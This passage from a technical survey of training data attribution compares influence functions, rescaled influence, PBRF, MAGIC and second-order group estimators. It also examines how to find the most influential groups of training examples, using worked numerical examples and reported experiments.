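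Two further experiments support this explanation. Rubinstein and Hopkins took smaller and smaller random samples from their dataset of film reviews. The ordinary and rescaled estimates were similar when there were many more reviews than features. As the number of reviews fell, ordinary influence became less accurate, while rescaled influence mostly stayed accurate but was imperfect in some samples. On Dogfish, which has more features than examples, they varied the penalty instead. Ordinary influence was accurate only with a strong penalty, while rescaled influence was accurate at every strength they tried.

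On cats and dogs, ordinary influence even ranked the groups incorrectly, because the relationship between predicted and actual effects differed greatly depending on how the groups were chosen. Rescaled influence remained accurate, which suggests that differences in leverage were the cause. The penalty may also have contributed, since Rubinstein and Hopkins fixed it at a small value for the new datasets, whereas Koh and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation. The high rank correlations from 2019 therefore don't hold for every real dataset, even with the same kind of model.

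Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested a simple form of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. They added a mislabelled test image, such as a car labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing it would change the model's score for that image. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the change, and rescaled influence came much closer. An auditor who relied on ordinary influence might overlook the image.

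### Why neural networks are harder to test

With logistic regression, a wrong prediction can only come from the estimate. With a neural network, there are at least four possible causes.

- The derivative may be wrong, because large networks require a rough approximation to the inverse Hessian.
- The original model may not be at a minimum, which the derivation assumes.
- The retrained model may differ from the original because training is random.
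- The effect of removal may really be non-linear, so that even a perfect derivative gives the wrong answer for a large group.

Only the last of these is an additivity error, so a low correlation with retrained networks may be weak evidence that the effects of examples don't add up.

Randomness alone can limit the correlation severely. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of a prediction as the sum of two parts:

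average of (prediction − outcome)² = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

The outcome of a single training run differs from the average over runs on the same data because training is random. No attribution method can predict this difference, because it doesn't depend on which data is present. Suppose randomness makes the outcomes of single runs vary as much as the choice of group does. Then a method that predicts every average perfectly has a correlation of only 0.71 with the outcomes of single runs. Averaging five runs per group raises this maximum to 0.91.

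The scores also vary from run to run. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changed. In one comparison, an example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared late.

Averaging over runs makes the target more stable, but it can hide real effects. Suppose a model trained on the full dataset always has a test loss of 2, and that without a certain group, half the runs end with a loss of 0 and the other half with a loss of 4. The average is still 2, so Δ(S) is zero even though removing the group makes the loss unpredictable. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how the whole distribution of outcomes depends on the dataset, and they identify training examples that change the distribution drastically without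 necessarily changing its mean. They also derive influence functions within this framework as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming that the loss is convex. This gives influence a meaning for neural networks, but it can still predict the effect of removing a large group poorly.

### A substitute for retraining

Another way to deal with randomness and incomplete training is to compare influence with something other than a retrained model. Juhan Bae and co-authors proposed such a reference in 2022, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained network and asks how the parameters would move if one tried to undo the training on group S while changing everything else as little as possible. In the form that Choi and colleagues use for groups, with the scale of a summed loss, the new parameters minimise

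Σ_D B_i(θ) − Σ_S ℓ_i(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ(D)‖²

The first term penalizes changes to the network's outputs on all the training data. B_i is a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between the loss on example i and its linear approximation at the original output. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the output. The second term rewards a higher loss on the group. The third penalizes changes to the parameters, and λ is the damping constant.

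If S is empty, the trained parameters θ(D) already minimise this expression, whether or not training reached a minimum of the original loss. There is also no new random initialisation. The curvature of the first and third terms at θ(D) is exactly the damped Gauss–Newton matrix that practical influence methods for neural networks are designed to invert. This matrix replaces the Hessian with a version that has no negative curvature. Influence calculated with it is therefore the correct first-order approximation to the PBRF, and any remaining error comes from non-linearity.

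Choi and colleagues report that, according to Bae's team, practical influence estimates for neural networks are closer to the PBRF than to the result of retraining without one example. This makes the PBRF a good test of whether an implementation works, but an estimate can match the PBRF closely without matching retraining. In the example of the ten numbers with a mean of 5, removing the two 10s changes the mean by −1.25, while the PBRF gives −10/(8 + λ) and damped influence gives −10/(10 + λ).

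| Damping constant λ | Summed influence | PBRF | Actual removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 10 | −0.50 | −0.56 | −1.25 |
| 90 | −0.100 | −0.102 | −1.25 |

Without damping, the PBRF equals the removal effect, and influence underestimates both. With strong damping, influence is within 2% of the PBRF, but both are less than a tenth of the removal effect. Damping adds curvature that remains after the group is removed, so it makes the effects in the PBRF closer to additive but does not change the effects of retraining.

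Choi and colleagues compared summed influences with the PBRF for 30% removals from a logistic regression on Dogfish, 10% removals from a small network on MNIST, and 1% removals from a larger image network on CIFAR-10. Each test used 100 random groups of equal size, so differences in size can't explain any of the correlation. The sums ranked the groups accurately but were less accurate in value. Multiplying each group's estimated parameter shift by a single fitted factor improved the predictions on all three models, so at least part of the error was in scale. Because the groups were random and the reference was the PBRF rather than retraining, the results are weak evidence of how accurate the sums would be for retraining a neural network without a coherent source.

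### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom retrain models in a way that isolates the error from assuming linearity. They fix the random starting point and the order of the examples, so that training on a given dataset always produces the same model. They can then measure how removing the group changes that particular model, rather than how it changes the average result of new training runs. Averaging these changes over many starting points and orders would give the usual removal effect.

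Their method, MAGIC, gives each example a weight w_i, which multiplies its gradient whenever training uses it:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t Σ_batch w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

All the weights are 1 in the original run. Since nothing else varies, the target at the end of training is a function of the weights, and its derivative can be worked out with the chain rule. The calculation runs backwards. It starts with the slope of the target with respect to the final parameters. At the last training step, it records how changing each weight in that step would have changed the target, and then converts the slope into one with respect to the parameters before the step. It repeats this for every step back to the first and adds up the records for each example. The estimate for a group is

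Δ(S) ≈ −Σ_S ∂f/∂w_i

This needs no Hessian inverse and no minimum, but it is still a first-order sum.

The earlier case of three copies of one training example shows the kind of error that remains. The parameter θ starts at 0, and each copy halves θ's distance to 1, so training ends at 0.875. When the target is θ itself, the derivative for each copy is 0.125, regardless of their order.

| Copies removed | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ |
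|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.250 | −0.375 |
| 3 | −0.375 | −0.875 |

The prediction for removing one copy is exact, so all of the error for two or three copies comes from interaction.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random groups of training examples of a fixed size and predicting the resulting loss on individual test examples. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96 when 1% of the data was removed. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97 when 1% of the instruction-tuning data was removed. On the same tests, the best existing methods reached 0.25 for the image network and did no better than random guessing for the language model. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, while those of TRAK and of EK-FAC, a Hessian-based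 influence method for large networks, had the wrong order of magnitude.

For small random removals, non-linearity is a minor problem and doesn't explain most of the poor performance of earlier methods. Inaccurate derivatives probably explain much of it, but the comparison doesn't completely isolate their effect. For instance, TRAK is designed to predict how a typical run would respond, while this test measures how one particular run responds.

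The correlation fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data. The decline was noticeable once they had removed 20%, though they describe it as slight. Because the derivative was exact and there was no randomness, they attribute the decline to curvature in how the target depends on the weights. A uniform shortfall, like the one seen in a simple average, would have left the ranking unchanged, so the size of the error must have differed from group to group, even though the groups were random and equally large.

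The sum should be less accurate for coherent groups. Like the random halves in the LDS, random 1% removals leave most near-copies of a document in place. The table of three copies suggests that the sum would underestimate the effect of removing all of them. Heo and colleagues have tested groups of similar examples, but the near-perfect correlations for MAGIC come entirely from random groups.

MAGIC also requires the results of training to change smoothly with the weights on the training examples, and many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. When training isn't smooth, a tiny change in one example's weight can change the derivative so much that it's useless for predicting the effect of removal. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the large-scale calculation that MAGIC uses and ways to make training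 smoother. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. Attribution then covers only the data used after that point, so it can't give the full effect of a source that also appeared earlier.

MAGIC is also limited by computation, because each target needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, that is about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of targets, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this by trying to recover the derivatives for many targets together, though its predictions for groups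 are still additive.

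## Finding the most influential group

Estimating a removal effect requires a group chosen in advance. The reverse task, which Hu and colleagues call most influential subset selection, is to find the k examples whose removal would change a result most. If the target's sign is chosen so that the change of interest is an increase, this means finding the group S of at most k examples with the largest Δ(S).

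There are far too many groups to try them all, so the usual shortcut is the top-k rule, which is to score every example and take the k with the highest scores, leaving out any with negative scores. If effects were additive, this would give the right answer.

### Checking whether a few observations decide a result

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use the top-k rule to check regressions in economics. If dropping 0.1% of the households in a study reverses its conclusion, the conclusion may not hold for a slightly different population. The target can be the coefficient, if the concern is its sign, or one end of its confidence interval, if the concern is statistical significance. The method adds up influences from the top of the sorted list until the total is large enough to reverse the conclusion, and the analyst then refits the regression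 without those observations.

One example is a trial of microcredit (small loans) with about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence of +4.95, so the predicted effect without it was +0.40. Refitting without that household gave +0.4. Removing 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant result in the opposite direction.

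The prediction was accurate because this regression only compares the average profits of two groups. If each group had about half the households, each household's leverage was about 1/8,000, and removing 15 reduced the curvature by at most 0.2%. The influential households had extreme profits, but plenty of other households remained in each group to estimate its average.

A result can be this fragile without any bad data. If the influences follow a normal distribution, Broderick and colleagues' formula implies that dropping the most influential 1% of n observations should move a coefficient by about 0.027√n standard errors. That is 2.7 standard errors for 10,000 observations and 27 for a million. Even a precise estimate from a large sample can therefore depend on 1% of the data.

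### Why a search for extremes finds the errors

The top-k rule in effect compares the estimated effects of a vast number of groups and selects the group with the largest. First-order sums underestimate the effect most for groups that supply nearly all the curvature in some direction. Such a group can have an enormous effect but a modest score, so the rule is most likely to miss groups of this kind.

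A high correlation between predicted and actual effects doesn't rule this out, because the correlation depends on typical groups, while the search depends on the most extreme one. In the logistic-regression model that Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse, the first-order error can also be much larger for the worst group than for a random group of the same size.

Suppose the aim is to raise the target in a least-squares problem as much as possible by removing five examples. Five of the examples are identical copies, each with an influence of 1 and a leverage of 0.18. Five others each have an influence of 2, negligible leverage, and no interactions with each other or with the copies. No other example has any influence. The table gives the actual effects, calculated with the formula for identical copies.

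| Copies removed | Others removed | First-order sum | Rescaled sum | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6.1 | 50.0 |

The five other examples have a higher first-order sum than the copies (10 versus 5), although removing the copies would change the target by 50. Rescaled influence raises each copy's score from 1 to 1.22, but the copies' total of 6.1 is still below the others' 10.

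Greedy search, which removes one example at a time and recalculates the scores after each removal, makes the same mistake. Removing one of the five other examples has an effect of 2, while removing a copy has an effect of 1.22, so the search removes one of the others first. That example interacts with nothing, so the remaining scores don't change, and the search then removes the other four. Even if it had started with a copy, removing a second copy would have added only 1.91, which is less than 2. Removing a copy becomes the better choice only after two copies are gone. Starting with the five others and swapping in one copy at a time doesn't help either, because the first swap lowers the effect from 10 to 9.2.

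Refitting the model without the five others would confirm the predicted change of 10, so the check would not reveal that a much more influential group exists.

### Amplification and cancellation

Hu and colleagues prove that the top-k rule can fail even in linear regression. In their setup, all but two of the labels fit a linear model perfectly, and the target is the prediction at a point that depends on those two examples. If the two have different leverages, some label errors make first-order influence misidentify the most influential single example. Rescaled influence corrects this, but for larger groups, even ranking examples by their exact individual effects can lead to the wrong group.

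The reason is the cross-leverage of two examples, h_ij = x_iᵀH⁻¹x_j, which measures how strongly the label of one affects the model's prediction for the other. Hu and colleagues show that the effect of removing both is

Δ({i, j}) = [(1 − h_i)(1 − h_j)(Δ_i + Δ_j) + h_ij m_ij] / [(1 − h_i)(1 − h_j) − h_ij²]

Here Δ_i and Δ_j are the exact single effects, and m_ij combines each example's prediction error with the target's sensitivity to the other example. If the cross-leverage is zero, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects. Otherwise, the h_ij² in the denominator enlarges the joint effect, as it does with the five copies. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. The m_ij term can also offset the single effects. They call it cancellation when this makes removing a group have a smaller effect than removing only some of its members.

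Cancellation can occur with as few as five points. Suppose we fit a least-squares line to (−1, 4), (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −15), and want to raise its height at x = 0 by removing at most two points.

| Points removed | Height at x = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | – |
| (1, −15) | 1 | +2 |
| (−1, 4) | 0 | +1 |
| (1, −15) and (−1, 4) | 0 | +1 |
| (1, −15) and one (0, 0) | 1.33 | +2.33 |

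Removing any of the other three points alone lowers the line at x = 0, so the top-k rule picks (1, −15) and (−1, 4). Removing both raises the line there by only half as much as removing (1, −15) alone. Before any removal, the line passes above (−1, 4), so that point pulls it down. Once (1, −15) is removed, the line passes below (−1, 4), so that point pulls it up.

Greedy search solves this problem by recalculating the scores after the first removal. It removes (1, −15), finds that removing (−1, 4) would now lower the line, and instead removes one of the points at (0, 0), which gives the best possible pair. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their setup, greedy search handles cancellation correctly for pairs as long as the most influential single example belongs to the best pair. They do not prove this for larger groups.

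Greedy search can still fail under amplification, because it starts with the most influential single example and never reverses a choice, and the best group may not include that example. A classical theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible total, but the theorem requires diminishing returns, and the copies have increasing returns.

Hu and colleagues also compared greedy search with the top-k rule on three real tasks: a linear regression predicting concrete strength, a logistic regression on the standard Waveform dataset, and a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. For each test example, both methods chose groups of various sizes to remove. For every task and group size, greedy search found groups with larger effects on average, and it outperformed the top-k rule on more test examples than the reverse. In the concrete regression,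 the top-k rule already used exact single effects, so the improvement must have come from interactions between training examples. For the neural network, the researchers averaged over five training runs and used approximations to limit retraining. Nobody knows which group is the most influential in these tasks, so the tests can't measure how close either method came to finding it.

The first-order top-k rule cannot rank examples for some targets. One is the total training loss, whose gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so every example has a first-order influence of zero.

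### Which searches fail on realistic data

In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) test whether each method can find a group of at most about 1% of the data whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. This test is more practical than requiring the method to find the most influential group, because an analyst would worry about any small group that reverses the result. In the table, a method succeeds if removing its chosen group and refitting changes the sign.

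| Data | Points that reverse the sign | Top-k, first-order | Top-k, exact single effects | Greedy, first-order | Greedy, exact single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Two populations | 10 of 1,010 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Little spread in the main data | 10 of 1,010 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
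| Gene activity in mice | 172 of 65,539 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| House prices and pool area | 3 of 340 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first dataset has 1,000 points scattered around a line with a slope of −1 and one outlier at x = y = 1,000,000. The outlier pulls the fitted line almost exactly through itself, which gives a slope of 1. Its error is then tiny, and its leverage is about 0.999999999. Removing it changes the slope by −2, but its first-order influence is only about −2 × 10⁻⁹, so the top-k rule picks an ordinary point instead.

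In the second dataset, 1,000 points near x = 0 follow a downward slope, and ten points near x = 25 are high enough to make the overall slope positive. Both versions of the top-k rule pick eight of the ten distant points and two ordinary ones. The two distant points that remain keep the slope at 0.28, whereas removing all ten distant points lowers it to −0.99. The ten points together supply about 96% of the curvature that determines the slope, but each supplies slightly less than 10%. Correcting the scores for leverage therefore raises them by only about a tenth, even though the effect of the whole group is roughly 25 times its first-order sum.

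The mouse data shows that removing more points doesn't necessarily change the coefficient more. The regression relates the activity of two genes, and the gene used as the predictor is inactive in 99.5% of cells. Greedy search reversed the coefficient's sign by removing 172 cells, while the top-k rule removed 656 and only lowered the coefficient from 0.54 to 0.36.

Greedy search with exact single effects was the only method to pass every test. Huang and colleagues recommend it when the computation is feasible, together with plots of the data, leverages and errors. The points that caused the top-k rule to fail all had very high leverage, and a simple plot would have revealed them.

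These results may make greedy search look more reliable than it is. In the real datasets, Huang and colleagues knew that a small group could reverse the sign only because at least one method had found it. If every method had missed such a group, the dataset would have seemed robust and not counted as a failure. They mention artificial datasets on which greedy search fails, but they found no realistic dataset on which the version with exact single effects fails. In the five-copies example, greedy search fails because unrelated examples have larger single effects than the copies. It isn't clear how often this happens in practice.

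### Masking

Statisticians have long called the problem in the second dataset masking. In regression diagnostics, masking occurs when one outlier hides another. Removing either barely moves the fitted line because the other holds it in place, so a measure based on single removals, such as the widely used Cook's distance, can miss both.

Huang and colleagues prove that additivity can fail in an extreme way when fitting lines through the origin. In their example, two points lie close together near the line y = x. As they move further from the origin, the sum of the exact effects of removing each point alone approaches zero, but the effect of removing both doesn't. If the remaining data has a slope of −1, removing both points changes the fitted slope by about −2.

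Many of the remedies are also old. In 1980, David Belsley, Edwin Kuh and Roy Welsch suggested removing outliers one at a time and refitting after each removal, much like greedy search today. In 1984, J. Brian Gray and Robert Ling used cross-leverages to look for groups of observations that act together. The cross-leverage of two examples can't exceed √(h_i h_j), where h_i and h_j are their leverages, so a pair can interact strongly only if their leverages are high enough. Large groups of near-copies are harder to spot, because each member's leverage can be tiny.

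Outlier detection and influential-group search have different aims, however. Hu and colleagues point out that an outlier is unusual regardless of the question being asked, whereas a group is influential only for a particular target. In the microcredit regression, a household with a very high profit influences the estimated effect of the loans but not the average profit of the group it doesn't belong to.

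### What a search can prove

The main advantages of additive search are that it is fast and its answers are easy to check. In a simulated regression with 75,000 observations and 50 features, Huang and colleagues ran the first-order top-k rule in 0.03 seconds. Greedy search with exact single effects took 76 seconds, and it would have taken longer if least squares didn't have a shortcut for calculating the effect of removing one example. Without such a shortcut, each step requires a separate refit for every remaining example, so choosing 100 of 10,000 examples takes about a million refits. Greedy search with first-order scores needs about 100 refits, and the top-k rule needs only one, to check its answer.

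If refitting the model without the chosen group reverses the result, the result depends on that group, even if the approximation that found it was poor. Broderick and colleagues note that the refit also gives an exact lower bound on the largest change that removing any group of that size could cause. Ruling out a false alarm takes only one refit, although for a neural network the check requires several training runs.

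The refit is worthwhile even when the predicted change is too small to matter. In the sparrow data, the top-k rule predicted that removing its chosen bird would leave a coefficient of −0.40, but the refitted coefficient was +0.40.

If the sign doesn't change after the refit, the analyst knows only that dropping this particular group doesn't reverse it. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the top-k rule to gene-activity studies, offers a partial defence. The approximation is most accurate for small groups, and few analysts will worry about a conclusion that changes only when many observations are dropped. But the approximation can fail for small groups too, as it did for the 172 mouse cells that the top-k rule missed, which were only 0.26% of the dataset.

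Proving that no small group can reverse a result is much harder. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi that, even for least squares, finding the exact smallest group that can reverse a result takes time that grows as the number of observations raised to a power, and that this power increases with the number of features.

Some researchers have instead developed algorithms that prove a lower bound on how many observations one must remove to bring a coefficient to zero. One, by Rubinstein and Hopkins, starts from the additive estimate and bounds its error. Suppose a coefficient is 5, the largest first-order sum for any 20 observations is 3, and the sum is provably off by at most 1 for every group of 20. Then removing any 20 observations lowers the coefficient by at most 4, so it stays positive. This bound doesn't identify an influential group, but a search can.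 If the proof rules out groups of up to 20 and a search finds a group of 35 whose removal brings the coefficient to zero, the smallest such group has between 21 and 35 members.

Huang and colleagues also tested two methods that use optimisation to find a small group whose removal brings a coefficient to zero. NetApprox, by Moitra and Rohatgi, lets observations have fractional weights. To get a group, an analyst has to convert the weights into a list of observations to remove. On the sparrow data, NetApprox correctly estimated that removing one bird was enough, but the conversion picked the wrong bird. With 50 features and 75,000 observations, NetApprox took about an hour. The other method, by Daniel Freund and Samuel Hopkins, can require each observation to be either kept or removed entirely. On the mouse data, one version returned a group of 1,712 cells, and another returned 172 cells whose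 removal left the coefficient slightly above zero.

These methods, and the algorithms that prove lower bounds, work only for single coefficients in least-squares regression. Hu and colleagues add that the guarantees of Moitra and Rohatgi and of Freund and Hopkins cover only special cases, such as data with very few features or with features that take just two values.

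## Estimators that add interaction terms to the sum

Interactions can also come from the target. Moving the parameters twice as far doesn't change a curved target by twice as much, so removal effects wouldn't add up even if the parameter shifts did. Basu, Heo, Choi and their colleagues have each proposed an estimator that corrects the usual sum for either the training curvature or the target's curvature, but not both.

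### Curvature in the target

Let δ be the parameter shift from removing a group, and let H_f be the Hessian of the target, the matrix of second derivatives of f at θ(D). To second order in the shift,

Δ(S) ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

Suppose that the parameter shifts for two disjoint groups S and T add up exactly, to δ_S + δ_T. Multiplying out the last term still leaves an interaction of

δ_Sᵀ H_f δ_T

The interaction is zero when the target is linear in the parameters. When the target is a loss that curves upwards and the two removals shift the parameters in the same direction, the interaction is positive, so the groups are redundant.

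The ten numbers in the earlier example have a mean of 5, and two of them are 10. The target is now the squared error on a test point whose value is 4, or f = ½(θ − 4)², which has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1 at θ = 5. The first-order shift from removing both 10s is −1, so summing the influences gives a predicted change in loss of −1.0. The second-order term adds ½ × (−1)² = 0.5, making the estimate −0.5. Retraining without the two 10s moves the mean to 3.75 and changes the loss by −0.47.

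The sum understates the parameter shift, which is actually −1.25, but overstates how much removing the group reduces the loss. It predicts a drop of more than 0.5, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and can't fall below zero.

The corrected estimate is close partly by luck. With the exact shift, the linear term would be −1.25 instead of −1, and the quadratic term would be 0.78 instead of 0.5. These two errors nearly cancel here, but not for other test points.

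| Value of the test point | Summed influence | With the target's curvature | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.78 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.03 |

When the test point is 6, removing the two 10s raises the loss. The sum underestimates this increase, both because it omits the target's curvature and because it understates the shift. When removing a group lowers the loss, the two errors have opposite signs.

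### Expanding the parameter shift

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) keeps the target linear and improves the estimate of the parameter shift. First-order influence uses only the rate at which the parameters start to move as the group's weight falls. The second-order estimate also uses how that rate changes.

They reweight the data in a slightly different way. As the group's weight falls, they raise the weight of every other example so that the total stays the same. If there is no penalty, this leads to the same retrained model, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. Let p = k/n be the fraction of the data that the group contains, and let H_S again be the group's contribution to the Hessian. In the form for removal, the estimate is

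θ(D∖S) − θ(D) ≈ [(1 − 2p) / (1 − p)²] H⁻¹ Σ_S g_i + [1 / (1 − p)²] H⁻¹ H_S H⁻¹ Σ_S g_i

Multiplying by ∇fᵀ turns this into an estimate of Δ(S). For groups of a given size, the part with a single H⁻¹ is a sum over members. The part with H_S is a sum over pairs, in which examples i and j contribute a multiple of

∇fᵀ H⁻¹ H_i H⁻¹ g_j

Here example j's gradient shifts the parameters, and the loss of example i's curvature changes how far they move.

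For a single example in a dataset of size n, the first-order shift is proportional to 1/n and the correction to 1/n², which is negligible when n is large. For a group of k examples, the correction can be proportional to k²/n², so it matters when the group is a large fraction of the data.

The formula is in effect a shortened version of the Newton step. In a direction where the group supplies a share s of the curvature, the Newton step multiplies the first-order shift by 1/(1 − s). Basu and colleagues' estimate multiplies it by

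(1 − 2p + s) / (1 − p)²

If the group's share of the curvature equals its share of the data, both factors are 1/(1 − p). This holds exactly for the ten numbers, where the estimate gives the exact shift of −1.25, and roughly for large random groups. For the five copies in a large dataset that supply 90% of the curvature in one direction, the estimate multiplies the sum by about 1.9, but the correct factor is 10. Like the Newton step, the estimate leaves out the third derivatives of the loss, which amounts to assuming the curvature of the remaining examples doesn't change as the parameters move.

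Basu and colleagues tested the estimate mainly on logistic regression, with the loss on a misclassified test example as the target. On a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points with five features, the estimate was fairly close to the results of retraining even when they removed a random 60% of the data, while the first-order estimate was far off. On MNIST, when they removed more than 36% of the images at random, the correction almost always raised the correlation with retraining by over 40%. For groups of images of a single digit, the gain was at least 15% at every size they tried, including small groups. Scaling every estimate by 1/(1 − p) wouldn't change these correlations, because each is computed over groups of the same size. The gains must therefore come from differences in the curvature that groups of the same size remove.

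Basu and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on MNIST and removed between 10% and 50% of the data. Both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with retraining, although the corrected one did marginally better. Removing so much data is a severe test of any estimate based on derivatives at a single point, so these results are weak evidence of how well the estimates work for small groups.

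The correction needs one more approximate multiplication by H⁻¹ for each group. On MNIST, this raised the average running time from 16.7 to 28.2 seconds. Basu and colleagues also used their formula to search for influential groups in a synthetic dataset of 20,000 points. They let the examples have fractional weights to make the search easier, and found groups with larger estimated effects than the top-k rule did. But they measured the effects with the same formula that the search maximised, so the comparison doesn't show whether removing these groups would have changed a retrained model more.

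### Expanding the target

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order parameter shift and expand the target instead. If δ_i = H⁻¹g_i is the first-order shift from removing example i, their estimate is

Δ(S) ≈ Σ_S ∇fᵀδ_i + ½ Σ_S Σ_S δ_iᵀ H_f δ_j

The double sum covers every ordered pair in the group. When i and j are the same example, the term corrects that example's own effect. When they differ, the pair appears twice, so it contributes δ_iᵀH_fδ_j to the estimate. In the mean example with a test point of 4, the estimated effect of removing one 10 is −0.5 + 0.125 = −0.375. For removing two 10s, the individual effects add up to −0.75, and the pair's interaction of +0.25 brings the estimate to −0.5.

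In binary logistic regression, the gradient of example i is (σ_i − y_i)x_i, where σ_i is the predicted probability of a positive label and y_i is the actual label, 1 or 0. Substituting this into the pair's term gives

δ_iᵀ H_f δ_j = (σ_i − y_i)(σ_j − y_j) x_iᵀ M x_j,  where M = H⁻¹ H_f H⁻¹

The factor x_iᵀMx_j measures how similar the two inputs are in the directions that matter for the target. If it is positive, the labels determine the sign of the interaction, because σ_i − y_i is negative when y_i = 1 and positive when y_i = 0.

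Suppose huskies are labeled 1 and wolves are labeled 0. If the model gives two similar huskies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their prediction errors are −0.2 and −0.3. The product of these errors is +0.06, so the huskies are redundant. A wolf that looks like the huskies might get a probability of 0.4. Its error is +0.4, and the product with the first husky's error is −0.08, so that husky and the wolf are complementary.

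The labels matter because they determine which way each removal shifts the model. Removing either husky makes the model less likely to predict "husky" for similar images, so removing both shifts it about twice as far. The quadratic part of the effect on the loss is four times as large as for one husky, while adding up the single removals only doubles it. Removing the wolf shifts the model the other way. If a husky and the wolf are removed together, the two shifts partly cancel, so the quadratic part is smaller than the sum of the quadratic parts for the two single removals. The formula also implies that an example the model predicts almost perfectly hardly interacts with other examples, however similar they are.

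Heo and colleagues extend the formula to deep networks by replacing the input x_i with the slopes of the network's raw outputs with respect to its parameters. With more than two classes, the prediction error becomes a list with one entry per class. If the model spreads its errors evenly over C classes, the product of the errors for two examples is C − 1 times as large in magnitude when they share a label as when they don't. With ten classes, redundancy within a class is therefore about nine times as strong as complementarity between classes, for equally similar examples. If the model only confuses huskies with wolves, redundancy within each of those two classes is as strong as complementarity between them.

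To check the estimated interaction term, Heo and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of examples from each pair of classes, in three image models. The highest averages came from pairs within one class, and the lowest came from visually similar images in different classes. This pattern matches what the theory predicts, but they didn't compare the estimates with interactions measured by retraining.

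Heo and colleagues also give an incomplete explanation of why sums underestimate the effects of similar examples. They attribute the shortfall to the interaction terms in the target and cite Hu and colleagues. But Hu and colleagues' target is a linear model's prediction, for which H_f is zero. The amplification Hu and colleagues found comes entirely from the curvature of the training loss, which Heo and colleagues' estimator leaves out.

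A quadratic estimate can also be far off when the shift is large. In the earlier case of a test example with a score of 0, removing a group that raises the score by 2 changes the logistic loss by −0.57, and the quadratic estimate of −0.5 is closer than the linear estimate of −1. If the score rises by 8 instead, the loss changes by −0.69, but the linear estimate is −4 and the quadratic estimate is +4. Calculating the loss at the estimated parameters, as Koh and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem. But the quadratic has the advantage of splitting into terms for pairs of examples, so one can see which examples interact and search for good groups without evaluating the target separately for each group.

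### Tests on groups of similar examples

Heo and colleagues compared their estimator with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model:

- logistic regression and a small network on MNIST
- a small network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images
- an image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10
- small networks that predict the strength of concrete and the severity of Parkinson's disease from speech recordings

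For each combination, they built 50 coherent groups. Each group contained a randomly chosen example and the 399 others with the most similar model predictions (99 others for the smaller concrete dataset). They retrained from scratch without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

The interaction term improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, by up to 0.67. First-order influence ranked the groups well on MNIST, but its correlation was close to zero in the harder cases. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as first-order influence. All the groups for a given model were the same size, so group size can't explain the correlations. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the choice of damping constant barely affected the corrected estimates. These are some of the best tests of coherent groups in neural networks, but they measure only how well the estimator ranks groups,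 not how accurately it predicts the sizes of the effects.

The choice of target probably favoured the interaction term. Training brings the slope of the average training loss close to zero, and if the test data is similar, the slope of the average test loss may be small too. When it is, first-order influence and Basu and colleagues' correction are both small, because both are multiplied by this slope, ∇f, and much of the effect comes from the curvature of the loss. Their own tests used the loss on a single misclassified example, which tends to have a much steeper slope.

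### Choosing training data

The interaction term can also help to select data. When examples are added instead of removed, the parameter shift changes sign but the quadratic term doesn't. If A is the set of examples selected so far and δ_A is the sum of their shifts, the estimated change in the target from adding example i is

−∇fᵀδ_i + δ_Aᵀ H_f δ_i + ½ δ_iᵀ H_f δ_i

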